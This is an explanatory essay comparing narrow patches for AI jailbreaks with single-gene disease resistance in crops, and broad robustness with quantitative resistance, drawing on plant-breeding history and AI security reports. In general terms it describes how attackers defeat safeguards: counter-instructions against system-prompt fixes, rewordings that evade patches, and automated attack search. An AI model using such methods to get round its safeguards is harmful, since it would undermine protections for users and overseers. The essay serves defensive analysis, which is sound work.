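# Narrow jailbreak patches and broad robustness, compared with disease resistance in crops

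## What do a jailbreak patch and a resistance gene have in common?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model into doing what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack. A resistance gene helps a plant withstand a disease. AI developers who learn of a jailbreak often train the model, or the filters around it, to stop that particular jailbreak. Plant breeders have done something similar for much longer. They found a gene that stopped a disease and bred it into new varieties, which farmers sowed over large areas. Pati, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the underlying complexities in breeding for disease resistance in crop plants*, trace deliberate breeding for resistance to 1900, when a researcher named Orton grew cotton on infected soil and kept the lines that withstood a wilt fungus.

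In the century that followed, single genes with large effects often failed within a few years of release, because new forms of the pathogen (the disease-causing organism) got past them. Resistance from many genes with small effects usually lasted longer. Perhaps narrow jailbreak patches will also fail quickly as new attacks get past them. This prediction could easily be wrong, since a fungus and a person typing prompts are very different opponents.

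### Jailbreaks and the usual repairs

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those they score as harmful. It also reviews past usage for patterns of misuse.

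People disagree about which layer of protection an attack must bypass to count as a jailbreak. After an AI researcher published a way around Fable 5's refusals, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not a true jailbreak because the strongest protections are in separate classifiers. A real one, the spokesperson said, would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with, say, a biological weapon. Common usage is looser. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on misuse detection for Google's models, defines jailbreaking as writing inputs that bypass safety training, the layer the spokesperson discounted. In Anthropic's own post, the term also has this looser sense and covers any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards.

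Jailbreaks differ in reach as well. Many unlock only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for universal jailbreaks, and by December 2025 it had found them in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

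The quickest way to fix a newly discovered jailbreak is to add a line to the system prompt, the standing text that developers place before every conversation, because this requires no retraining. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the earliest form of this defense. Developers added a short instruction saying that a certain function was off, and attackers soon learned to add a counter-instruction saying that it was on. Later versions are more elaborate, including one that automatically searches for the wording that best blocks a collection of known attacks.

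A deeper fix is to train the model further. The developer gives the model examples of the attack, each paired with the response it should produce, and adjusts the model's internal parameters until it produces that response. This is called adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues describe the hope that training on a diverse enough set of attacks will also teach the model to resist attacks outside the set.

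The developer can also retrain the classifier and leave the model unchanged. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The company trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives. Some classifiers use written rules, so repairing them partly means editing those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff rewrote the rules of a very broad biology classifier to let more benign requests through.

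Any of these repairs is a narrow patch if it targets one discovered attack or a small set of them. Broad robustness is resistance that also holds against attacks the defender has not seen. It comes in degrees, and Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible for any model. The repairs also stay the same between updates, which is why *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) classes system prompts, safety training and external classifiers together as static mechanisms. An attacker can keep working against the same defense until it is updated.

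### Testing against a list, testing against a person

Suppose a developer collects 200 prompts that get a forbidden answer by presenting the request as a scene in a play. She trains the model to refuse them. When she runs the same 200 again, the model refuses every one, so the attack success rate (here, the share of attempts that work) falls to zero. Then someone who wants the answer notices that theatrical framings no longer work and tries other framings until one does.

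The 200 prompts are a static attack set, a fixed list of known attacks that a developer uses for training or testing. The person at the keyboard is using an adaptive attack, developed against the particular defence in place. The developer's result of zero was correct for the static set, but it gave almost no information about how well the defence would resist an adaptive attack.

Researchers draw the same distinction in work on prompt injection, a related problem in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes static attacks as fixed templates used without observing the deployed defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers now commonly test jailbreak defences on recycled lists of prompts that worked against an earlier model.

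Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's parameters, attackers who see its numerical scores, and attackers who see only the text it returns. Even the last group, who have no inside knowledge, can adapt by trying an attack, looking at the result and revising the attack.

### Races, major genes and quantitative resistance

Plant pathologists encountered a version of the static-list problem early. A fungus that looks like one species under the microscope may consist of many variants, each able to infect some varieties of a crop and not others. In 1911, as Pati and colleagues recount, Barrus showed that samples of the fungus that causes bean anthracnose differed in which beans they could infect. Such variants of a pathogen are called races, and they are defined by which resistance genes they can overcome.

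Researchers identify a race by infecting a standard set of plant lines, each carrying a known resistance gene, and noting which lines fall ill. *The evolving battle between yellow rust and wheat* (Bouvet, Holdgate and colleagues, 2021) describes surveys that have tracked the yellow rust fungus this way across the main wheat-growing regions. The best-known race of a related disease, stem rust, is Ug99. According to *Toward combining qualitative race-specific and quantitative race-nonspecific disease resistance by genomic selection*, Ug99 overcame *Sr31*, a resistance gene that breeders had deployed widely in wheat, and severe epidemics followed in eastern Africa in 2004.

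*Sr31* is a major resistance gene, which means a single plant gene with a large effect, usually one whose product detects a particular molecule made by the pathogen. That effect can depend on which samples of the pathogen infect the plant. Barley that carries the gene *Mla8* shows no trace of powdery mildew after infection with certain samples of the fungus. But those samples are extremely rare and absent from farmland, so the gene gives no protection in the field, as *Major Genes for Powdery Mildew Resistance in Research and Breeding of Barley* explains. This gap between greenhouse and field results resembles what happened to the developer with her 200 prompts.

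Quantitative resistance slows a disease without stopping it, and it usually comes from many genes of small effect. *An introduction to disease resistance in cereals and oilseed rape*, a guide from the British farm levy board AHDB, explains that one minor gene gives little protection, but breeders can combine several to reach a moderate or high level of resistance that does not usually fail suddenly. Major-gene resistance can fail suddenly when a new race of the pathogen arrives, leaving the variety with only its minor genes for protection.

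In 1963 the plant pathologist J. E. Van der Plank introduced the classic terms for this contrast, vertical and horizontal resistance. Laville (1972), in *Nouvelles orientations des recherches théoriques et pratiques sur la résistance aux maladies*, explains that the names came from Van der Plank's charts, which plotted how varieties fared against several races of a pathogen. Resistance to only some races appeared along a vertical axis, and resistance to all races appeared along a horizontal one.

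There is a statistical test behind the names. Researchers expose several varieties to several races, record how much disease develops in each pairing, and split every result into four parts:

disease = overall average + effect of the variety + effect of the race + interaction

The interaction is the part of the damage that depends on the particular pairing of variety and race. In an invented example, variety A has 10% of its leaf area diseased under race 1 and 80% under race 2, and variety B has the reverse. On average the varieties are equally good and the races equally harmful, so the whole difference is interaction, and the resistance is vertical. In a second example, variety C has 20% diseased under race 1 and 30% under race 2, and variety D has 50% and 60%. Race 2 adds 10 percentage points of disease in both varieties, and C has 30 points less than D under both races, so there is no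 interaction. C's advantage is horizontal resistance, which is incomplete here because C still gets diseased.

"One gene", "vertical" and "short-lived" are not synonyms, though the vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. Laville notes that horizontal resistance usually rests on many genes but can rest on only a few. AHDB names two single genes that have stayed effective for many years, *mlo* against mildew in spring barley and *Pch1* against eyespot, a stem disease of wheat. Bouvet and colleagues report that two yellow rust races that turned up across Europe in 2011 infected varieties whose adult-plant resistance, a typically partial kind, had until then been durable. *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* points to growing evidence that pathogens can adapt to quantitative resistance too. Durability, how long a defence stays effective while it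 is widely used and under attack, is a separate property that only time in the field reveals, as AHDB warns alongside its own 1-to-9 resistance ratings.

### The two side by side

| Crops | AI systems | What the pair shares |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Deployed model with its safeguards | The same target wherever it is in use |
| Race | Attack family | A group of attackers or attacks that gets past some defences and not others |
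| Major resistance gene | Narrow patch | A strong effect on a particular target |
| Quantitative resistance | Broad robustness | Some effect on attacks in general |
| Acreage | Number of users | How much there is to gain from getting past the defence |

Some of the pairs in this analogy fit better than others. Researchers usually sort jailbreaks by technique, such as role-play, obfuscation or manipulation over several steps, whereas a pathogen race is defined by which resistance genes it can overcome. Whether two prompts share a technique therefore doesn't determine whether they get past the same safeguards.

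The fourth row has a bigger problem because quantitative resistance is a mechanism, partial and usually involving many genes, while broad robustness is a result. Van der Plank's "horizontal" resistance is a closer match, and his test carries over fairly easily. In a table with models as rows, attack families as columns and attack success rates as entries, a narrow patch should show up as an interaction between model and attack family. But many small defences in an AI system need not add up to broad robustness, and a single mechanism could provide it.

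### What has to be true for the comparison to teach anything

Breeders' experience is informative about AI only if the forces that wore down resistance genes also act on patches. Three matter most.

One is selection by attackers, meaning that methods that get past the defence have to spread at the expense of methods that fail. In a wheat field this happens unaided, because only spores that can infect the new variety leave descendants there. With jailbreaks, people copy the ones that work, though how easily they can do so varies a great deal. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores "discoverability", giving the top score to a technique that is already public and zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Selection can also happen on a single attacker's computer. One of the automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues used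 is a genetic algorithm in which a language model proposes the mutations. If neither copying nor search were common, a narrow patch might last for years because nobody was improving on the attack it blocked.

For a major gene to be easy to defeat, the pathogen must also be able to alter or drop the molecule that the gene's product recognises and still infect plants. *Multiple Translocation of the AVR-Pita Effector Gene among Chromosomes* attributes the rapid rise of new races in rice blast and other fungal diseases to the loss of function of one pathogen gene, sometimes through deletion of the whole gene. The parallel for a jailbreak would be a rewording that the patch doesn't recognise and that still gets an equally useful answer.

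It is uncertain whether AI safeguards are generally that easy to escape, and the answer seems to differ between models. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, reported more than a hundredfold spread in the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, with no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. These figures measure the effort or money needed to find a jailbreak, but not what the attacker gives up once it is found, which is the closer equivalent of a fungus having to do without a useful molecule.

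Finally, many people must be using the same defence. Laville states that the larger and more uniform the area under a crop variety, the stronger the selection for a race that can attack it. Bouvet and colleagues report that the yellow rust genes *Yr9*, *Yr17* and *Yr27* all failed after farmers had sown wheat carrying them over large acreages. Popular AI models look like an extreme case, since one set of classifiers may screen conversations with users all over the world. Still, the number of users is only a rough stand-in for acreage, because every hectare of susceptible wheat feeds the fungus, while somebody using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet contributes nothing to an attack on it. The pressure on a safeguard depends on how many people are trying to break it and how much a working method is worth to them, so a model with few users but dangerous abilities could face more pressure than a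 popular one.

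## Why do single resistance genes so often fail?

In 1905 the British plant breeder Rowland Biffen showed that a single gene could determine whether wheat resisted yellow rust. As Pati and colleagues recount, the second generation of his crosses had three susceptible plants for every resistant one, as Mendel's rules predict. Fungi soon began to overcome resistant varieties, which many people had expected to control plant diseases permanently. The genetics behind these failures stayed unclear until the 1940s, when an American flax breeder began to study inheritance in the fungus as well as in the plant.

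### Flor's crosses

Harold Flor worked at a US Department of Agriculture station in North Dakota. According to the Max Planck Institute for Plant Breeding Research's *Plant immunity*, one of his main goals was to breed flax that could resist flax rust. Flax rust is easier to cross under controlled conditions than many rusts because it completes its whole sexual cycle on flax. Many other rusts mate on a different plant from the crop they damage, as wheat stem rust does on barberry.

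Flor crossed a race of the fungus that could infect a given flax variety with a race that the variety resisted. He bred a second generation from the offspring and tested those cultures on the same variety. If the variety had one resistance gene, about a quarter of the cultures could infect it. The rest could not, because the fungus inherits two copies of each gene, and one working copy of the relevant gene is enough for the plant to detect the fungus. Varieties with two, three or four resistance genes gave the ratios expected if the same number of separate fungal genes were involved. For example, only one culture in 16 should be able to infect a variety with two resistance genes, and only one in 256 should be able to infect a variety with four.

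So each resistance gene in the plant had its own counterpart in the fungus. Plant pathologists call this the gene-for-gene relationship. For a single pair of genes, it works like this:

| | Fungus makes the molecule | Fungus has lost or altered the molecule |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant has the matching gene** | Plant resists | Disease |
| **Plant lacks the matching gene** | Disease | Disease |

A fungus that makes the molecule is avirulent on plants with the matching gene, meaning it cannot infect them, while one that has lost or altered the molecule is virulent on those plants.

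Flor inferred all this from breeding ratios. In the 1990s researchers isolated some of the flax genes, and later identified the matching rust genes. The rust genes encode proteins that the fungus secretes and that activate receptors inside the plant's cells, as *The genome sequence and effector complement of the flax rust pathogen* explains.

A fungus makes proteins that can get it detected because these proteins, called effectors, help it infect plants that cannot detect them (Jones, Staskawicz and Dangl, 2024, *The plant immune system*). A pathogen typically sends scores or hundreds of different effectors into a plant. If the plant detects even one, it usually mounts a defence strong enough to stop the infection, which is why a single gene can protect so completely.

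A single resistance gene is easy to escape because the pathogen has to change only the one effector that the plant detects. Effectors overlap in what they do, so the pathogen can often manage without that one. The change is also simple, since there are usually many more ways to break a gene than to build a new one. If the pathogen can't manage without the effector, a single resistance gene may last for decades.

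Real plants and fungi don't always fit the table. Some genes in Flor's data came in several variants, each with a different pattern of recognition, and Pati and colleagues point out that later writers often reduced his model to a strict one-to-one rule that he never intended. The model also applies to pathogens that feed on living cells, such as rusts and mildews. With some fungi that feed on dead tissue, the effect can reverse, so that a plant gets the disease only if it detects the fungal protein.

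### The arithmetic of an escape

Mutations from avirulence to virulence are rare, and McDonald and Linde (2002) argue in *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance* that they would not defeat a resistance gene on their own. The mutations become dangerous when farmers plant the gene, because the few virulent spores then have an advantage and make up a larger share of the population each generation.

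Suppose that the virulent type leaves *w* times as many descendants per generation as the avirulent type. The ratio of virulent to avirulent spores then grows by a factor of *w* each generation:

odds after *t* generations = starting odds × *w*^*t*

As an illustration, with invented numbers, let one spore in 100 million be virulent at the start and let *w* be 10.

| Generation | Virulent to avirulent | Virulent share of the population |
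|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000,000 | 0.000001% |
| 4 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 7 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A survey of the fungus would probably find nothing worrying for the first six generations, but by the ninth, the new race makes up 90% of the population.

The virulent type's starting odds matter much less than the size of its advantage. If the type were a hundred times rarer, at one in 10 billion, it would reach parity only two generations later. If *w* were 2 instead of 10, parity would take about 27 generations instead of eight.

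In the simplest case, *w* depends on the share of wheat acreage that carries the resistance gene. If spores land at random on a region's wheat and nine tenths of it carries the gene, an avirulent spore can grow only on the remaining tenth, while a virulent spore can grow anywhere. The virulent type therefore has a tenfold advantage, assuming it loses nothing by changing its effector. If half the wheat carries the gene, the advantage is only twofold. If a tenth carries it, the advantage is about 1.1, and the virulent type takes about 175 generations to reach parity. This arithmetic underlies Laville's point about large, uniform areas of one variety.

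The odds that a single resistance gene will fail depend first on how often the pathogen mutates. In an example from McDonald and Linde with a mutation rate of one in 100,000, a population of a million contains about ten mutants and a population of 100 million contains about a thousand. The rate in yellow rust seems to be lower, at a few mutations per million in each generation for any one stretch of DNA.

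A rust strain with two working copies of the gene has to lose both to become virulent. At one in 100,000 per copy, about one spore in 10 billion would lose both at once. A population of 100 million would produce such a double mutant only about once in 100 generations. Rarity does delay the failure of resistance here, because the formula covers only the time after a virulent spore exists. The wait is much shorter for larger populations and for strains that have already lost one copy.

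Something similar should be true of a patched jailbreak. The patch may hold for a long time if a rewording that gets past it is hard to find. Once somebody has posted that rewording online, the difficulty of finding it no longer matters much.

### Boom and bust

Single resistance genes have usually gone through what McDonald and Linde describe as a boom-and-bust cycle. A gene with a large effect spreads over a wide area of farmland, then the pathogen population adapts and the gene stops working. The best-documented examples involve the rusts and powdery mildews of cereals. Britain set up its national survey of cereal pathogens in 1967 after one such bust, when yellow rust broke out on Rothwell Perdix, a wheat variety that had been resistant.

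A pathogen race that overcomes a resistance gene can arise by local mutation, arrive from elsewhere, or come from mating that recombines existing genes. McDonald and Linde consider the most dangerous pathogens to be those that reproduce both sexually and asexually. Mating creates many gene combinations, and asexual reproduction then copies the most successful ones unchanged. If the asexual spores also travel far on the wind, as rust and mildew spores do, a successful strain can spread across a continent.

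Researchers first found Ug99, a race of wheat stem rust that overcame the widely used gene *Sr31*, in Uganda in 1998. *Emergence and Spread of New Races of Wheat Stem Rust Fungus* (Singh, Hodson and colleagues, 2015) records its arrival in Kenya in 2001, Ethiopia in 2003, Yemen in 2006 and Iran in 2007. By 2014, Ug99 and its close relatives had reached 13 countries. Variants that could overcome two more genes, *Sr24* and *Sr36*, appeared in Kenya in 2006 and 2007 respectively. By 2015, 34 known stem rust genes were ineffective against at least some of the lineage, while at least 39 still worked. *Ug99 (Race TTKSK)*, a page from the international maize and wheat research centre CIMMYT, estimates that 80–90% of the world's wheat varieties are susceptible to Ug99 or its variants. That figure describes potential risk, since Ug99 has not reached most of the world's wheat fields.

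Varieties that resisted Ug99 could still fail against other races of stem rust. In Ethiopia the most widely grown of these varieties was Digalu, which relied on the gene *SrTmp*. In August 2012 researchers confirmed that a race to which Digalu was highly susceptible had reached the country, probably from the Middle East. It stayed so rare that they did not detect it again until early October 2013, but by mid-November a severe epidemic had begun. Singh and colleagues report that Digalu crops lost up to 100% of their grain across more than 10,000 hectares. *Evaluation and identification of stem rust resistance genes* estimates that farmers in southern Ethiopia had planted between 20,000 and 40,000 hectares of the variety. The following season they had no seed of varieties resistant to the new race.

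The timing looks a lot like the table above. The race was almost invisible for fourteen months, then became an epidemic in about six weeks. The match may be partly luck, because weather and the crop's growth stage also affect when rust becomes visible.

The wheat gene *Yr15*, which protects against yellow rust, lasted much longer. Breeders moved it into bread wheat from a relative, wild emmer, in the late 1980s and used it widely from the late 1990s. According to *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust*, it gave almost complete protection for over three decades. AHDB's *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* reports that in late March 2025, several supposedly resistant varieties developed yellow rust in a trial near Sunderland, in north-east England.

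Pathologists took early samples of the fungus from three varieties that had been highly resistant. They tested the samples on 18 wheat lines with known resistance genes, and all the samples could overcome *Yr15*. Genetic sequencing of two samples suggested that the new strain had evolved from a lineage already present in Britain. AHDB's *Large falls in winter wheat yellow rust disease resistance confirmed* (2025) dates the mutation to around late 2024.

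Affected varieties covered almost 60% of the UK's wheat area, according to Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust risk narrows winter wheat choice for 2025-26*. Rothamsted Research notes that these included the three most widely grown. AHDB cut the resistance ratings of a dozen varieties by two to five points on its nine-point scale. An early warning and a dry spring helped farmers apply fungicide in time. By the 2026 season, observers had seen the new virulence in 13 European countries, according to the Global Rust Reference Center's *Onwards spread of Yr15-virulence in Europe in 2026* (2026).

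The simple acreage model fits this case poorly. With 60% of the area under *Yr15*, *w* would be 2.5, and a mutant that began as one spore in 100 million would need about 20 generations to reach parity, too many for a single winter. The strain may have been around for longer than anyone noticed. National averages also hide what happens in individual fields. Where a crop depends on *Yr15*, the older strains can hardly reproduce, so a mutant can cause a serious local outbreak while it is still rare nationally. The new race may have other advantages. In the Global Rust Reference Center's greenhouse tests, it seemed to cause more disease across a wide range of wheat varieties, and the researchers don't yet know why.

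It is also unclear how common the strain became. Niab's *Wheat Rusts* (2026), from the institute that runs the British survey, reports that 76% of the 24 samples it tested in detail could overcome *Yr15*. But people are probably more likely to send in rust from a variety that was supposed to be resistant, so the national share could be lower.

Oats in Ireland are a slower and less certain example. Reilly, Finnan and colleagues (2024), in *Breadth of resistance to powdery mildew in commercial Oat cultivars*, note that the disease can reduce yields by 10–40%. They concluded that three resistance genes, *Pm1*, *Pm3* and *Pm8*, no longer work in Ireland, while six others still protected oats against an Irish sample of the fungus. They attribute the loss of resistance partly to over-reliance on one variety, Barra, since 1985. Barra's role is an inference, because a test on today's mildew can show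 only which genes have stopped working.

People wrote about all of these cases because a gene had failed, so the cases show how suddenly resistance can collapse, but not what proportion of single genes fail or how long a typical one lasts. Robin, a Kenyan wheat released in 2011 that probably relies on *SrTmp*, began to suffer from stem rust three years later, while *Yr15* lasted for a generation.

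### Why breeders kept using single genes

Breeders understood the boom-and-bust cycle for much of the twentieth century but, for practical reasons, kept releasing varieties that depended on one effective gene. A breeder can infect a tray of seedlings and know within weeks which plants carry a major gene, because the others fall ill. Partial resistance takes much more work to select for, because it becomes visible only after several cycles of infection and varies with growing conditions.

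A major gene can also hide whatever other resistance a plant has. Nick Bird of the seed company KWS makes this point in Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* (2026), though he acknowledges that major genes are far easier to use in a breeding programme. As long as *Yr15* kept every plant free of rust, a breeder could not easily tell which plants had other resistance too. The difference became obvious in 2025, when some varieties that probably carry *Yr15* barely changed in AHDB's ratings because they also had other effective genes, while others lost five points.

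Breeding is also slow. Bird says that a new variety takes around ten years and that breeders must assess more than 50 characteristics in that time. They have to divide their attention between disease resistance and all the others, and a gene that worked when the programme began may have failed by the time the variety reaches the market.

Complete resistance appeals to growers and to retailers who want unblemished produce, while partial resistance may leave visible disease. The first company to sell a resistant variety can win a large share of the market during the boom, even if everyone expects a bust later. A company that spends years combining several genes has less to gain, because plant variety rights protect the variety but not its genes. Competitors can use the variety in their own breeding programmes and release its genes one at a time, allowing the pathogen to overcome each gene separately.

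Official ratings don't account for this. AHDB bases its ratings on how varieties perform in the field, normally over three years. Breeders do not always disclose which resistance genes a variety has, and Paul Gosling, who manages the list, told Farmers Weekly that AHDB has limited expertise to interpret genetic information. A wheat that depends on one resistance gene can therefore score as well as one with several until that gene fails.

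Farmers add to the problem because each has good reason to sow one of the best-performing varieties. Ten varieties now cover 75% of Britain's wheat area. No single farm has much effect on the fungus, but together they create a large, uniform crop that favours a new race. Replacing vulnerable varieties also takes years. In 2026, a year after *Yr15* failed, half of the wheat in British fields was still vulnerable to yellow rust, and about 40% of the new varieties being considered for the official list carried the same gene.

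## What makes some crop resistance last?

For about thirty years, *Yr15* looked as if it might never fail. Plant pathologists cautiously call resistance with such a record "durable", which Roy Johnson defined in 1981 as staying effective while farmers widely grow a variety that has it. *A benefit of high temperature* (Webb, Oña and colleagues, 2010) adds conditions from his later work, which require the resistance to have held for a long time, in several environments, and in weather that suits the disease. Without these conditions, a gene could seem durable only because few farmers grew it or because a run of dry summers kept the disease away.

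The definition can only be applied in retrospect. It doesn't explain why a resistance has lasted or predict whether it will last another year. *Yr15* arguably met the definition and then failed.

Even thorough testing in advance can miss strains that overcome a resistance gene. *Mlo-Mediated Broad-Spectrum and Durable Resistance against Powdery Mildews* (Dreiseitl, 2024) describes two barley genes, *mlo* and *Mlp*, that worked in tests against many samples of powdery mildew at several locations and seemed able to stop the whole species. *mlo* still works, but *Mlp* has become much less effective in the Czech Republic. Nobody found a strain there that could overcome it before 2012. Then farmers began to grow varieties with the gene, and by 2023 almost 70% of the fungus there could infect them. Testing samples from Israel would have revealed the risk, since 96% of those collected from wild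 barley in 1997 could already overcome *Mlp*.

### Many small effects

As a class, quantitative resistance has a much better record of lasting than major genes. It acts on a disease that spreads in cycles, in which a spore must enter the leaf, the fungus must grow there for some days before making its own spores, and the lesion must then expand and keep producing them. *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* (2017) lists stretches of plant DNA that interfere at each of these stages. In maize, one hinders a leaf blight fungus as it enters and another as it spreads.

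Small effects at each stage multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lesion on a susceptible variety leads to ten new lesions per cycle. A second variety reduces the chance that a spore infects, the size of each lesion, and the number of spores per unit area of lesion by a fifth each. Each lesion on this variety leads to 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about five, new ones. After five cycles, one original lesion has led to 100,000 on the first variety and about 3,500 on the second.

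Trials in small neighbouring plots tend to underrate partial resistance. In *Concepts in plant disease resistance*, Vale describes a 1975 experiment with leaf rust on barley. In plots far apart, the most susceptible variety had over 2,000 times as many rust pustules as the least susceptible. In small plots side by side, it had at most 25 times as many, presumably because spores blew across from the worst-infected plots.

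A single mutation doesn't let a pathogen fully overcome resistance that comes from several genes. In a model by McDonald and Linde, a plant has five resistance genes of equal effect, and the fungus has five genes that can counteract them, with two copies of each. Each copy that favours the fungus lets it cover another 5% of the leaf, up to 50% with all ten.

Suppose a strain covers 20% of the leaf and a mutant with one more favourable copy covers 25%. If spore numbers follow leaf area, the mutant's advantage *w* is 1.25. Starting from one spore in 100 million, it would need about 83 generations to become as common as the old strain, compared with eight when *w* was 10, and it would still have five steps to go. Real populations may move faster because they often contain several favourable variants already and can combine them by mating. But McDonald and Linde point out that mating also breaks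 up good combinations.

Researchers don't know how much of the durability comes from the number of genes. Brown (2021), in *Achievements in breeding cereals with durable disease resistance in Northwest Europe*, suggests that quantitative resistance may work largely through the plant's later defences, and less through the detection of particular molecules. If so, a fungus could not escape by losing a molecule, however few genes were involved. The genes that researchers have isolated don't settle the question. By 2017 they had isolated only about 15 with partial effects. Some of these encode detectors, as major genes do, while others encode transporters or enzymes.

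### How well has quantitative resistance lasted?

In *Durability of Quantitative Resistance in Crops*, Cowger and Brown (2019) reviewed the long-term evidence, including ratings of varieties in yearly trials, and found that quantitative resistance has usually lasted much longer than major-gene resistance. Some quantitative resistance has eroded, especially where farmers grew the resistant varieties widely and epidemics came regularly, but generally more slowly than major-gene resistance.

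Breeders in north-west Europe controlled powdery mildew differently in spring barley and winter wheat. In spring barley, they introduced a new major gene about once every three years from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, and the fungus overcame every one, sometimes within two years. In British winter wheat, they made most of their progress through quantitative resistance. They discarded plants that looked too diseased, sometimes scoring them only as acceptable or too susceptible, and knew very little about the genes involved. Brown uses this history to reject the common view that quantitative resistance is always hard to select for. Mildew was one of the most serious leaf diseases of wheat until the early 1980s. By 2021 it could be hard to find in the drier parts of Britain, and only two recommended varieties in 40 years had scored as low as 3 out of 9 for resistance.

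Wheat's resistance to yellow rust faced a harder test in 2011, when a diverse new population of the fungus, originally from eastern Asia, spread through western Europe. Until then, the region's breeders had faced an asexual population with little variety. The new strains soon overcame major resistance genes in the wheat varieties Warrior and Torch. Quantitative resistance in many other varieties kept working, and two varieties, Crusoe and Revelation, stayed strongly resistant through further changes in the fungus in 2014 and 2016. This is the closest example of broad robustness in the crop record, because nobody had selected these plants against the new strains.

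This protection did not work against every race, though. Bouvet and colleagues saw adult-plant resistance fail against races that had appeared that same year. A few varieties became more resistant when the fungus changed, so at least part of their resistance must have depended on the strain. *Concepts in plant disease resistance* likewise disputes the usual assumption that resistance from many genes works equally against all races. *Durable resistance* (2014) notes growing evidence of such race-specific effects, but says their consequences for durability are still unknown.

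Laboratory work also shows that quantitative resistance can erode. In several experiments, researchers repeatedly passed a fungus or virus through partly resistant plants, and it became better at infecting them. After eight years of selection, a parasitic worm of potato roots overcame a stretch of plant DNA that has a large effect on resistance and works by skewing the worms' sex ratio towards males.

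Gradual loss of resistance in the field is hard to detect. Partial resistance varies with the weather, and strains of the pathogen differ widely in how much damage they do, so this variation hides a small yearly change. British ratings can also miss a decline because AHDB fixes points on its scale by reference to established control varieties. If a fungus became more aggressive on every variety, including the controls, the ratings might hardly change.

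Cowger and Brown suspect that the published evidence is biased in the opposite direction, because journals are more likely to publish a report that a resistance has failed than one that nothing happened for twenty years. They also suggest that detector genes have a misleading reputation for strength, because breeders chose the strongest ones and academics then studied those. Weaker detectors exist, and pathogens adapt to them slowly enough for breeders to keep up. Brown concludes that breeders can treat them as durable over a decade or more. That conclusion depends on how fast breeders work as well as how fast the pathogen adapts, since a defence that erodes over fifteen years is good enough if breeding its replacement takes ten.

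Brown was also optimistic about the general trend, writing in 2021 that boom and bust was mostly over in the region, but *Yr15* failed four years later.

### Two single genes that lasted

A single gene can provide lasting resistance. Breeders have used the wheat gene *Lr34* widely since the early 20th century, according to *Harnessing adult-plant resistance genes to deploy durable disease resistance in crops*, and it still slows leaf rust, yellow rust, stem rust and powdery mildew. It works against all races of each disease, but its protection is only partial, and it does not help seedlings in the field.

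*Lr34* encodes a transporter, a protein that moves substances across a cell membrane. *Abscisic acid is a substrate of the ABC transporter* identifies one of those substances as abscisic acid, a hormone involved in plants' response to stress. Wheat has two versions of the gene, and only one gives resistance. According to *Drought Stress Responses and Resistance in Plants*, rice seedlings given that version accumulated more of the hormone, switched on genes that it controls, and resisted disease. The fungus grows more slowly, but the plant does not kill its infected cells, as plants often do after detecting a pathogen. This mechanism does not seem to depend on recognising one fungal molecule, so losing a molecule would not be an obvious way for the fungus to overcome the resistance.

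As a side effect, *Lr34* makes the tip of the uppermost leaf die early, which helps breeders identify plants that carry the gene. The resistance may be possible without this damage. In *The Lr34 adult plant rust resistance gene provides seedling resistance*, Rinaldo, Gilbert and colleagues (2017) transferred the gene to durum wheat and obtained plants in which it was more active than usual. These plants resisted rust even as seedlings, without the early leaf ageing.

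The barley mutation *mlo* fits the rule about many genes even less well, because its protection against powdery mildew is almost complete. Researchers first produced it artificially in 1942 and later found a natural version in traditional Ethiopian barley. The first commercial varieties followed between 1979 and 1986. In the Czech Republic, *mlo* was in one of the eight spring barleys registered from 1993 to 1995 and in 22 of the 23 registered from 2021 to 2023. Dreiseitl reports that varieties with *mlo* were the most resistant to mildew there for 38 years, in a country where mildew is the most frequent disease of unprotected barley. By Johnson's standard, this is about the strongest evidence there is of lasting resistance.

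Most major genes give the plant a detector, whereas *mlo* is a broken gene. The working version, *Mlo*, makes a protein that the fungus needs to enter the leaf's outer cells. *Novel CRISPR/Cas9-Derived mlo Alleles in Barley* describes how, without this protein, the plant cell builds an unusually large plug of wall material at the point of attack, which stops the fungus early. To overcome *mlo*, the fungus would presumably have to gain a new way in, which is much harder than losing the molecule a detector recognizes.

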